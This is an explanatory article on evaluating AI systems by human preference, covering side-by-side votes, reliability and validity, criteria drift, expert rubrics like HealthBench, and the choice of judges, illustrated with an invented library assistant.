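# How to measure whether an AI system is useful and good by human preference

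## What a human preference can tell about an AI system

Preference evaluation measures the quality of an AI system through people's opinions of its output. In the usual set-up, called a side-by-side comparison, a person (the judge) makes a request, reads answers from two systems and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge's choice is a preference judgement, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Companies that build language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, use these judgements when deciding which version to release. Buyers consult them too, often through Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers and the operator turns the votes into a ranking. The methods are older than language models, and most come from survey research, psychometrics (the theory of psychological testing)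 and the study of how people use computers.

### Why ask people at all

Some requests have answers that can be checked. A sum has one result, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them, so checking the answer works better than asking people which answer they prefer. Most requests to a chatbot don't seem to have a single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 and used a second model to sort them by whether they allow one valid answer or several. It counted 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones, about three to one. The ratio is rough, since the sample left out long requests and conversations of more than one turn. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance,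 finding information and writing. Requests for advice and writing mostly have no single right answer, though requests for information often do.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that evaluators fall back on preferences, rubrics or live comparison when no reference answer exists. A rubric is a written list of scoring criteria. Someone has to choose those criteria, so a rubric still depends on human preference.

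People are also worth asking because they know what they wanted. Research on search engines has long used this idea. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reserves the name "gold" assessor for someone who knows the topic and also had the need behind the query. An expert without the need is "silver", a person with neither is "bronze", and gold judgements are the standard for checking the rest. But someone who had the need may not know the topic. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, for example, usually can't tell whether the answer got the law right.

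*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written statements. The paper attributes this to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Participants often did not recognise which method served them better, and many handed their decisions to the less accurate AI. The experiment gives a fair reason to show judges two answers instead of asking them to describe a good one.

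### Three things called preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation in which a person ranks X above Y, whether or not X is in fact better. This doesn't specify when the person ranks them or how much information they have. Suppose a public library's website has an assistant, A, that answers patrons' questions, and the library is considering replacing it with B. A patron researching her grandfather asks where to find local newspapers from the 1920s.

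She sees both answers and picks B's because it is clear and names an online database. A preference vote collects this immediate choice, which takes her a few seconds and is based on what she can see on the screen. She may not have had a preference before somebody asked for one, and that problem needs separate checks.

Suppose that over the next three months she has both assistants available and mostly opens A. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences", and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone. One advantage of using behaviour is that the stakes are real. But *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists several reasons to distrust it as a guide. Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and perhaps she opens A because its button is on the home page. People also repeat choices that harm them, as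 addicts do. And people adapt to having little, so a patron used to poor service may be content to keep using a poor assistant.

Suppose she follows up B's answer and finds that the database starts in 1950. A's answer was duller, but it pointed to the microfilm in the basement, where the newspapers are. Knowing this, she would pick A. Her preference is now closer to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls ideally considered preferences, which are those a person would hold after thorough deliberation, calm, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no easy way to work them out. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends a more modest standard, the preferences that people are able to form from accurate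 information and careful judgement. Under this standard, being informed is a matter of degree, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. An evaluator can therefore apply it without giving judges unlimited time and knowledge, for example by giving them the sources or asking them again a week later.

The library should care most about the informed judgement, and the quick choice is the cheapest to collect. So the practical issue is when the quick choice is good evidence for the informed one. Fumagalli quotes a condition from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson that fits here: preferences reliably indicate what is good for people if people seek their own benefit and are good judges of it. For a birthday poem the condition is easy to meet, since everything that matters about the poem is on the page. For the 1920s newspapers it fails,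 because the coverage of the database is not on the page. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes to a similar position by another route. People construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things without being the final target. (More information would not cure every problem either: a fully informed person can still want something harmful.)

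### Construct, reliability, validity

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that "helpful", "safe" and "good at reasoning" are also abstract and often disputed concepts, and that people who evaluate AI should use social scientists' measurement tools.

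A *construct* is the quality a question is meant to measure, such as usefulness. The measurement fails when judges understand the construct differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one judge may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A disagreement between those judges comes from a badly worded question, even though it looks like a difference in taste.

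*Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it on the same thing. It fails when a judge picks B in the morning and A in the afternoon from the same two answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". The two replies often hardly differed, yet voters named a winner 79% of the time. The researchers regard these choices as arbitrary, and presumably many voters would choose differently if they judged the same replies again.

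*Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Thomas and colleagues recall a failure from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Several teams in its early web search track tried using the links between pages and concluded that links didn't help or made results worse. Links are extremely helpful in real web search. The teams reached the wrong conclusion because the test's tasks and criteria of relevance did not resemble the way people use the web, and rerunning the test would have produced the same result.

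As that case suggests, judgments can be reliable without being valid. A judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently rate the wrong quality. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo last updated in June 2026, makes the same point about a bias towards answers in a particular position. Such a bias can be perfectly reliable, so a reliability analysis will miss it.

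Validity also depends on how people use a result. Shepard (2016) describes how, after a century of disagreement, the American professional standards for testing came to require evidence that supports a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose. An Arena ranking may be a valid measure of what Arena's visitors like, but it may not be valid for choosing a library assistant, especially as Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of Arena's prompts concern programming and software development.

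### What a vote leaves out

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) gives a widely applicable definition of usability as the extent to which particular people can use a system to reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", typically time, effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is how far a person's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, not a property of the product alone, so the same assistant can have high usability for a student and low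 usability for a retired genealogist.

A preference vote measures only part of that definition. The patron looking for newspapers reaches her goal when she has the newspapers in front of her, but she votes long before then. She can judge effectiveness only as far as she can check an answer by reading it. The only part of efficiency she notices is the time it takes to read the answer, because she doesn't yet know that she will waste an afternoon on the wrong database. She can report fully on how the answer strikes her. So a vote mostly captures satisfaction, and only the early part of it, since the standard refers to satisfaction that results from actual use.

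Mathematical questions with a definite answer make it possible to measure how often voters prefer the correct reply. Jung and colleagues took such questions from Arena votes cast between April and July 2025, had two AI models mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 comparisons where the models agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. In another 67%, both replies were right, but voters still named a winner in 56% of those comparisons, so something other than correctness decided those votes. Voters chose wrong answers to problems that included complicated formulas and calculations involving discounts, taxes or square roots.

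A rate of 74% is much better than a coin toss, so votes do carry information about effectiveness. But voters could often have checked the answers to these questions with a calculator. They couldn't check a legal answer or the coverage of a newspaper archive that way, so the rate would probably be lower for those.

### Judgements that train the system

Developers also use preference judgements to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects judgements on pairs of answers and trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that each judge has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgements of people who disagree recovers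 the true signal. Where those assumptions fail, the reward model may learn the effects of the question's wording, differences in how judges read it, or random clicking.

Win rates on sites like Arena are sensitive to answer length, answer order and the choice of judge, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. If judges favor long answers, a reward model trained on their votes will reward length, and the tuned system will write long answers for everyone, including people who never voted. More votes from judges with the same bias will show an improvement and won't expose the error, because that bias affects both the system and the test.

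### From a need to a decision

A preference measurement has six stages, from a need to a decision. Someone turns the need into a criterion and then into a question. Judges answer the question, an analyst combines their judgements into a score, and someone uses the score to make the decision. Most of these stages map onto the four-level framework from political science that Wallach and colleagues use.

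| Link | In the invented library | Level in Wallach and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Patrons want to find material without waiting for a librarian | Background concept: everything people might mean by a good assistant |
| Criterion | The answer leads to a source that covers the question and that the patron can get hold of | Systematized concept: one explicit definition |
| Question | "Which answer would help you more with this request?" | Measurement instrument |
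| Judgement | One judge picks B's answer about newspapers | Measurement |
| Score | B's win rate over all comparisons | Measurement, combined by a rule that belongs to the instrument |
| Decision | Keep A or switch to B | Outside the four levels, though its consequences bear on validity |

With more than two systems, the score often comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number. The difference between two systems' numbers predicts how often people will prefer one to the other.

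Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. In the library, this would mean going from "we want a good assistant" to "which answer do you prefer?" without writing down what makes an answer good. Each judge then applies a private criterion, and nobody can say afterwards what the score measured. Writing the criterion down also lets librarians and patrons argue about it without knowing any statistics, whereas few of them could challenge a scoring formula.

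A loosely worded question does the most harm to a preference evaluation when the two systems are nearly equal, because a small bias can then decide the result. It does little harm when one answer is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judges plausibly hold stable preferences in those cases. There is therefore some truth both in the view that existing evaluations are widely used and more or less work, and in Wallach and colleagues' reply that "more or less" is not good enough once people put the systems to real use.

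The library recruits 40 judges, and each makes 10 side-by-side comparisons between A and B. B wins 220 of the 400 comparisons, or 55%. The library doesn't yet know whether the same judges would choose the same way next week, or whether they checked any of B's answers before picking them. It has to decide whether to switch to B, given that patrons are used to A and replacing it would take money and staff time.

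## Finding out what users need and turning it into criteria

The library's staff guessed at their criterion, that an answer should lead to a source the patron can get hold of. Asking patrons what they want from an assistant often won't produce a better one, because many will say "accurate" or "easy to use", which doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. Thomas and colleagues note that searchers may not be fully aware of what they are after. Research on interface design offers an explanation and suggests that chatbots make the problem worse.

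### The gulfs between a user and a system

The cognitive scientist Don Norman described the use of any device as a cycle of seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out which actions to take, carries them out, perceives what the system did, interprets it, and compares the result with the goal. The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what people intend and the actions the system offers them. A library patron who wants to see only books that are on the shelf today, but can't find the filter in the catalogue, faces this gulf. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the system displays and what people can understand from it. The same patron may see "in transit" beside a title and not know whether to go to the branch.

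Interface designers have mostly taken the second stage, forming an intention, for granted. A calculator has a fixed set of functions, so its designer hardly needs to ask how the user decided what to calculate. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that designers can no longer take intention for granted when a system accepts any request in ordinary language. Users then face a *gulf of envisioning*, in which they have to imagine what the system can do, how to ask for it, and what a good result would look like. The library patron may not know that the assistant can search newspapers by date. She may not realise that "old newspapers" and "local newspapers from the 1920s" will bring different answers. She will also struggle to judge the answer she gets if she hasn't pictured a good one.

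That last difficulty matters most for evaluation. People who write a retirement toast by hand decide as they write which stories to tell and how sentimental to be. Someone who types "write a toast for Taylor" has to judge a finished text without having made those decisions. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to have trouble saying whether the system could do better, and to fixate on the first draft they see. Their paper is a theoretical argument supported by an analysis of three interfaces, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Newer models are presumably better at inferring what a short request means, but they can't give users their own standard for judging the result. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge.

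A side-by-side comparison helps a little, because the second answer is an example of what else was possible. It doesn't help when both answers lack the same thing.

### Standards change when people see outputs

People who can't describe a good answer in advance may still recognise one. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with experience of building products on language models try to turn such judgments into written criteria. A model had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence describing each one. Participants had up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud, to produce automatic checks that would separate good outputs from bad. A tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, participants edited them and gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for checks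 that matched their ratings.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were as they graded. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Another participant regretted choosing criteria before grading, and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

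A judge who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault has learned something else to check for. A decision to relax a rule because the model keeps breaking it is harder to assess, since the rule may have been unrealistic or the judge may be lowering the standard to match what the system already does.

The study by Shankar and colleagues, with nine people and one task, shows that criteria drift happens to experienced practitioners, but not how common or how large it is. The researchers go further and conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, since the criteria depended on the outputs, but their sessions were too short to test this.

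A later study with a longer gap is more reassuring. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers rated the ideas on eight fixed dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and on overall quality from 0 to 10. One human-written idea appeared unchanged in both rounds, and none of them knew it would. The reliability of the overall score for that idea was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect repetition. An individual's score had to move by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that the person had changed their mind.

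The AI-generated ideas in the second round came from a system that the team had tuned on the first round's ratings. They scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44 points, and the team found no gain after correcting for that rise. The 0.44-point rise could itself be due to chance (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the study is better evidence that scores are noisy than that they generally drift upwards. Each dimension's weight in the overall score did not detectably change.

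People who already know their field and work from a fixed list seem to keep their priorities, even though their scores vary. Criteria drift may occur mainly while people are still finding out what they want, in which case much of it can happen during a pilot. But a written list doesn't guarantee that people will keep the criteria separate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of chatbot answers kept confusing and merging theirs, and that over two rounds they grew more familiar with the criteria without necessarily judging more accurately.

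Evaluators who fix their criteria before anyone has seen outputs will miss faults that nobody imagined. Changing the criteria midway, however, makes early and late judgements incomparable. Suppose that halfway through the library's 400 comparisons, the judges hear that B often misstates whether a book is on the shelf, and they start checking. B wins 120 of the first 200 comparisons and 100 of the last 200. The library's total of 220 wins, or 55%, is then an average of 60% under one standard and 50% under another. The total would have been different if the judges had started checking earlier.

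Comparing answers side by side gives some protection when judges become stricter, because they become stricter with both answers. It doesn't help when judges begin to care about something that only one system gets wrong.

### A procedure: explore, freeze, then judge

The practical solution is to let the criteria change during a pilot and then stop changing them.

To find out what patrons need from an AI system, library staff spend a few days at the enquiry desk, noting what patrons ask and what they do with the answers. They see several patrons walk to a shelf and come back because the book is out. They also interview patrons about the last thing they tried to find and where the search went wrong. Patrons can describe a real search without having to imagine what an AI system could do, and their accounts include details that a wish list would leave out.

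Staff collect real requests from the desk and, with permission, from the assistant's logs. They keep the original wording, even when it is vague or misspelt, and record the circumstances, such as which branch the patron uses and when they need the material.

A dozen patrons judge a pilot batch aloud, looking at answers to requests they made themselves. TREC, the series of shared search tests, has a similar practice. Thomas and colleagues explain that the people who will judge the results first develop the topics, so they know what each query meant. The batch should mix unlabelled answers from A and B. If every answer came from A, patrons would discover only A's faults, and the criteria would penalise those while missing B's. Twenty answers per patron is a reasonable start, although that number comes only from one participant in the EvalGen study.

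**Write the criteria.** In the pilot, patrons complain about three things, and "helpful" becomes three criteria.

| What patrons did or complained about | Criterion | How a judge checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a suggestion that didn't cover their question | Finds the item | Open the source and see whether it covers the request |
| Went to the shelf and found the book on loan | States its availability correctly | Compare the answer with the catalogue record from that moment |
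| Gave up on a long answer while standing at the desk | Is short enough to act on | After one reading, say what the patron should do next |

According to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each criterion in such a list should be objective and test one thing, and together the criteria should cover everything that matters without overlapping. Covering everything is usually impossible. The need for objectivity is the reason for the table's third column. *ExecRubrics* (2026), drawing on older research on educational assessment, notes that raters who are given vague criteria may fall back on a general impression.

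Grading an empty answer is also a quick way to find badly written criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on summarising clinical evidence, does this and requires every criterion to be marked "not met". The library would have failed this test if it had defined "short enough to act on" as "under 80 words", because an empty answer meets that limit. The wording in the table passes because nobody can say what to do next after reading an empty answer.

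Staff date the list of criteria and stop editing it. The real judging uses requests and answers that were not in the pilot, because the criteria were fitted to the pilot's answers and might work less well on others. If a judge later notices a serious new fault, the library should either save it for the next round or add it and have every earlier item judged again. Zhang and colleagues also recommend repeating some unchanged items in each round, so that a change in how the judges rate isn't mistaken for a change in the systems.

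### One question or many

After settling on its criteria, the library could still ask a single overall question ("Which answer would help you more with this request?"). It could instead ask about each criterion separately, or write a checklist for each request of the facts a good answer must contain.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared overall choices with task-specific checklists, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, the team had one model write documents at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in matters such as depth and precision. Each lawyer chose between pairs of documents on some tasks and, on others, scored each document against a checklist written by legal experts. Overall choices favoured the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, and checklist scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties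 as half. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7.

The single question's lead over the checklists may partly reflect length, because the better documents also tended to be longer. The team regenerated the weaker documents to make them the longer ones and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. On the team's assumptions, about 66% of the choices' advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage lowers the single question's score from 66.9% to roughly 56%, hardly better than the checklists. This correction is probably too large, since a legal memo may be longer because it deals with more of the difficulties, and checklist scores could benefit from length too.

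When the researchers used the checklists to compare documents from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A checklist can't distinguish two systems if its items don't cover the ways they differ.

In web search, by contrast, a checklist brought an AI judge closer to people's choices. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports that the judge picked the same set of search results as people 68.7% of the time when it scored usefulness directly and 79.3% of the time when it used a checklist. Agreement barely changed when every criterion had the same weight (79.0%), but it fell to 72.8% without the criteria that take points off for faults. This doesn't contradict the lawyers' results, because the study compared the checklist with a direct score, not a side-by-side choice.

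The library has reason to use both an overall choice and ratings on the listed criteria. An overall choice is quick and can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't show why the judge made it. If B wins 55% of the votes while misstating availability twice as often as A, the library needs to know both facts. The judges should make the overall choice first, so that the list doesn't influence it. Their ratings can still show a halo effect, in which a judge who likes an answer rates it higher on every criterion, so someone else should check availability against the catalogue.

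### HealthBench and its physicians

The best-known set of expert checklists for AI is HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available, with negative scores counted as zero.

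The newspaper request from the library shows the effect of the penalties. Suppose its checklist gives 5 points for naming a source that covers the 1920s, 4 for correctly explaining how to access that source, and 1 for making the next step clear. It subtracts 6 for sending the patron to a source that doesn't cover the period. A's dull answer about the microfilm earns 9 of 10 points, or 0.9. B's answer is clear and correctly explains how to open the database, so it earns 5 points, but the database starts in 1950. The penalty brings B to −1, which becomes 0. Without the penalty, B would have scored 0.5 despite sending the patron to the wrong source.

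The example also shows how much depends on who sets the points. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose the weights without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. Adding up points also means that many small merits can make up for a serious gap. *ClinConsensus* addresses this by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of its criteria. The library could similarly fail any answer that doesn't find the item, even if the answer is brief.

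Even when experts write the criteria, they can disagree about whether an answer meets them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. In nearly all cases two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of the agreement could be due to chance, because physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases. HealthBench's own report gives agreement between physicians as 55% to 75%. The data cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so they don't show how well physicians agree on the thousands that were each written for a single conversation.

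Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians are explain little of this, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Missing information has a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the information was complete but the medicine itself was unsettled, the rate was only 13.4%. This is a good reason for the library to record each patron's branch and deadline with the request, but it shouldn't expect too much from doing so. These categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

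### Inferring the weights from overall scores

An evaluator can try to infer the weights instead of choosing them. Judges rate each answer on every criterion and give it an overall score, and a regression then estimates how much each criterion contributes to that score. Zhang and colleagues obtained their researchers' priorities this way. The usual regression is linear, so it gives each criterion a fixed weight, regardless of the ratings on the others.

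Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the library's judges score answers from 0 to 10, with these averages and equally many answers in each cell:

| | Availability wrong | Availability right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | 1 | 2 |
| Right item | 2 | 9 |

A linear regression assigns 4 points to each criterion. It predicts a score of 3.5 for an answer with the right item and the wrong availability, but the judges gave that answer 2. A manager who read the weights would expect better searching alone to add 4 points, but it adds only 1 while availability stays wrong. No pair of fixed weights can represent the judges' preference for having both right together.

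When some combinations of ratings are rare, a linear model can reverse the order of importance of two criteria. Kitch and Shah therefore assume only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method balances fitting the data closely against staying close to a linear model, and chooses the balance by testing predictions on held-out data. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it cut the estimated error in recovering people's preferences by up to 69% compared with linear regression, though the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. With only three yes-or-no criteria, the library can skip the method and print the average for each combination, as in the table.

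People also combine the same criteria differently. In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a paper's contribution predicted its overall rating far better than soundness or presentation did. Using a simplified model, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the way the community as a whole does.

An inferred weight measures what influenced the judges, which may differ from what matters to them. Judges who can't see the library's catalogue can't tell when a response is wrong about whether a book is available, so availability will get a weight near zero. The library would be wrong to conclude that patrons don't care whether the book is available.

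### When the checklist omits something

Regression can only weigh the criteria on the list. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to faults that aren't on it. They took medical answers written by a model, inserted a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and used an AI judge to score both versions on the checklists of HealthBench and two other medical tests. The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the safe one. On HealthBench's checklists, the original won in about 60% of pairs, counting ties as half, where chance would be 50%.

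Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Dosage errors were among the errors that reviewers most agreed were serious, and among those that the checklists were worst at detecting. A checklist's writer can require the right drug but can hardly list every wrong dose a model might invent. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. But it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, and in practice nobody would know in advance which errors need criteria.

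These were errors of fact, but a list of criteria can also leave out something that users notice at once. Suppose B answers a patron's question about debt advice briefly, finds the book and gives its availability correctly, but does so in a faintly scolding tone. B meets every criterion on the library's list, and the patron closes the window. Patrons can show their dissatisfaction in their answer to the overall question and explain it in a comment box ("Was anything wrong or missing?"). If patrons repeatedly choose the answer that meets fewer criteria, staff should read those pairs before deciding that the patrons are mistaken. The patrons may have noticed something that belongs on next year's list, or they may just have liked the more confident answer.

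## Choosing the judges, the tasks and the question

Once the library has fixed its criteria, it has to decide who will judge the 400 comparisons, which requests to include and exactly what to ask the judges. Any of these decisions can move B's win rate by five points, the difference between 55% and an even split.

### Users, the public or experts

The judges could be the library's own patrons, a paid sample of the public or librarians. Patrons have real needs, but those who volunteer are probably the website's keenest users, and patrons often can't tell whether an answer is right. A recruitment company can supply people of any age or background, though few of them will share a patron's needs, such as finding a local newspaper from the 1920s. Librarians can check an answer against the catalogue, but they may prefer a thorough answer that a patron in a hurry would find tiresome.

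Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest considering how subjective the judgement is when choosing judges. Their scale runs from observable facts, such as how many times a name occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on people's own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about an observable fact means that somebody made a mistake. People disagree about subjective judgements for good reasons, so the judges should represent the people who will use the system. The library's criteria fall at different points on this scale. One librarian with the catalogue open can settle whether an answer states availability correctly. A reference librarian is the best judge of whether a source covers the request, and only patrons can say whether an answer is short enough for them to act on.

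Which members of the public an evaluator asks also matters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants and therefore has a commercial interest in the answer. Their study, HUMAINE, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety, before naming an overall winner.

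Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since overtaken those in the study, and its findings on differences between groups are now more useful than the overall ranking. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. A conference abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* calls the study DIVERSE and gives slightly smaller numbers, 21,352 participants and 27 models, but also ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

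Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and nearly equal models swap places easily. But the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from each group, so noise alone shouldn't make age stand out from ethnicity and politics.

To estimate what the whole population would prefer, Petrova and colleagues weighted the groups to match census figures. The library can similarly weight its judges to match its patrons. Suppose that 30 of its 40 judges are under 55 and choose B in 180 of their 300 comparisons, or 60%. The other ten are 55 or over and choose B in 40 of their 100, or 40%. B therefore wins 220 of all 400 comparisons, or 55%. But if half of the assistant's users are 55 or over, each age group should count for half, and B's win rate becomes (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%.

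Each older judge now counts for three times as much as each younger one, so the result depends heavily on ten people. Recruiting 20 from each group at the start would be better. Weighting also corrects only for recorded characteristics. People over 55 who take part in paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and giving them more weight doesn't change that.

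### What experts add

Specialised work needs expert judges, because neither patrons nor a paid sample of the public can judge it reliably. For OpenAI's *GDPval* test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own work. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are published. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces something like a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo.

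Other professionals from the same occupation then judged the results. They saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which could come from a model or a human expert, and ranked the pieces. Each model attempted each task three times, and three judges compared each attempt with the human's work, making nine comparisons per model for each task.

Experts took more than an hour on average to make a comparison. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%. So even with long experience and plenty of time, experts often disagree about which piece of work is better, and an evaluator who asks only one expert can't tell whether others would share that expert's view.

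In 2025 the strongest model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports much higher scores for newer models, with GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%.

Later results on these tasks come from AI judges instead of professionals. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* reported scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' work in the first version, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. A panel of judges now does this on 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis'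 *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1,856. Each score has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively level. The scores only compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a professional would still prefer a colleague's work.

Expert judging is expensive. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. At that price, 400 reviews would cost the library about $34,000. The answers it needs judged are far shorter, so a librarian could check each pair in a few minutes, but checking all 400 would still take up a noticeable amount of a small library's staff time. The library could sensibly have patrons make all 400 overall choices and librarians check sources and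 availability for a random sample of them.

### Real requests and fixed sets

Patrons' own requests are the best guide to what patrons will ask. A fixed set lets the library put the same requests to next year's assistant.

The problems with fixed sets of tasks are easiest to see with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a live site for comparing such agents, notes that a fixed set is reproducible. But it gradually stops resembling real use, because people's tasks change with the software they use and with what agents can do. Replacing the tasks on a schedule helps, but each set is still public while it is in use, so a developer could train a system on it. In open-ended work, whether a result is acceptable also often depends on the person who asked for it.

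In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of anonymous agents in matching computer environments and collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and open-ended requests. The ranking from these votes put some agents in the opposite order from fixed benchmarks, and the team calls these reversals striking.

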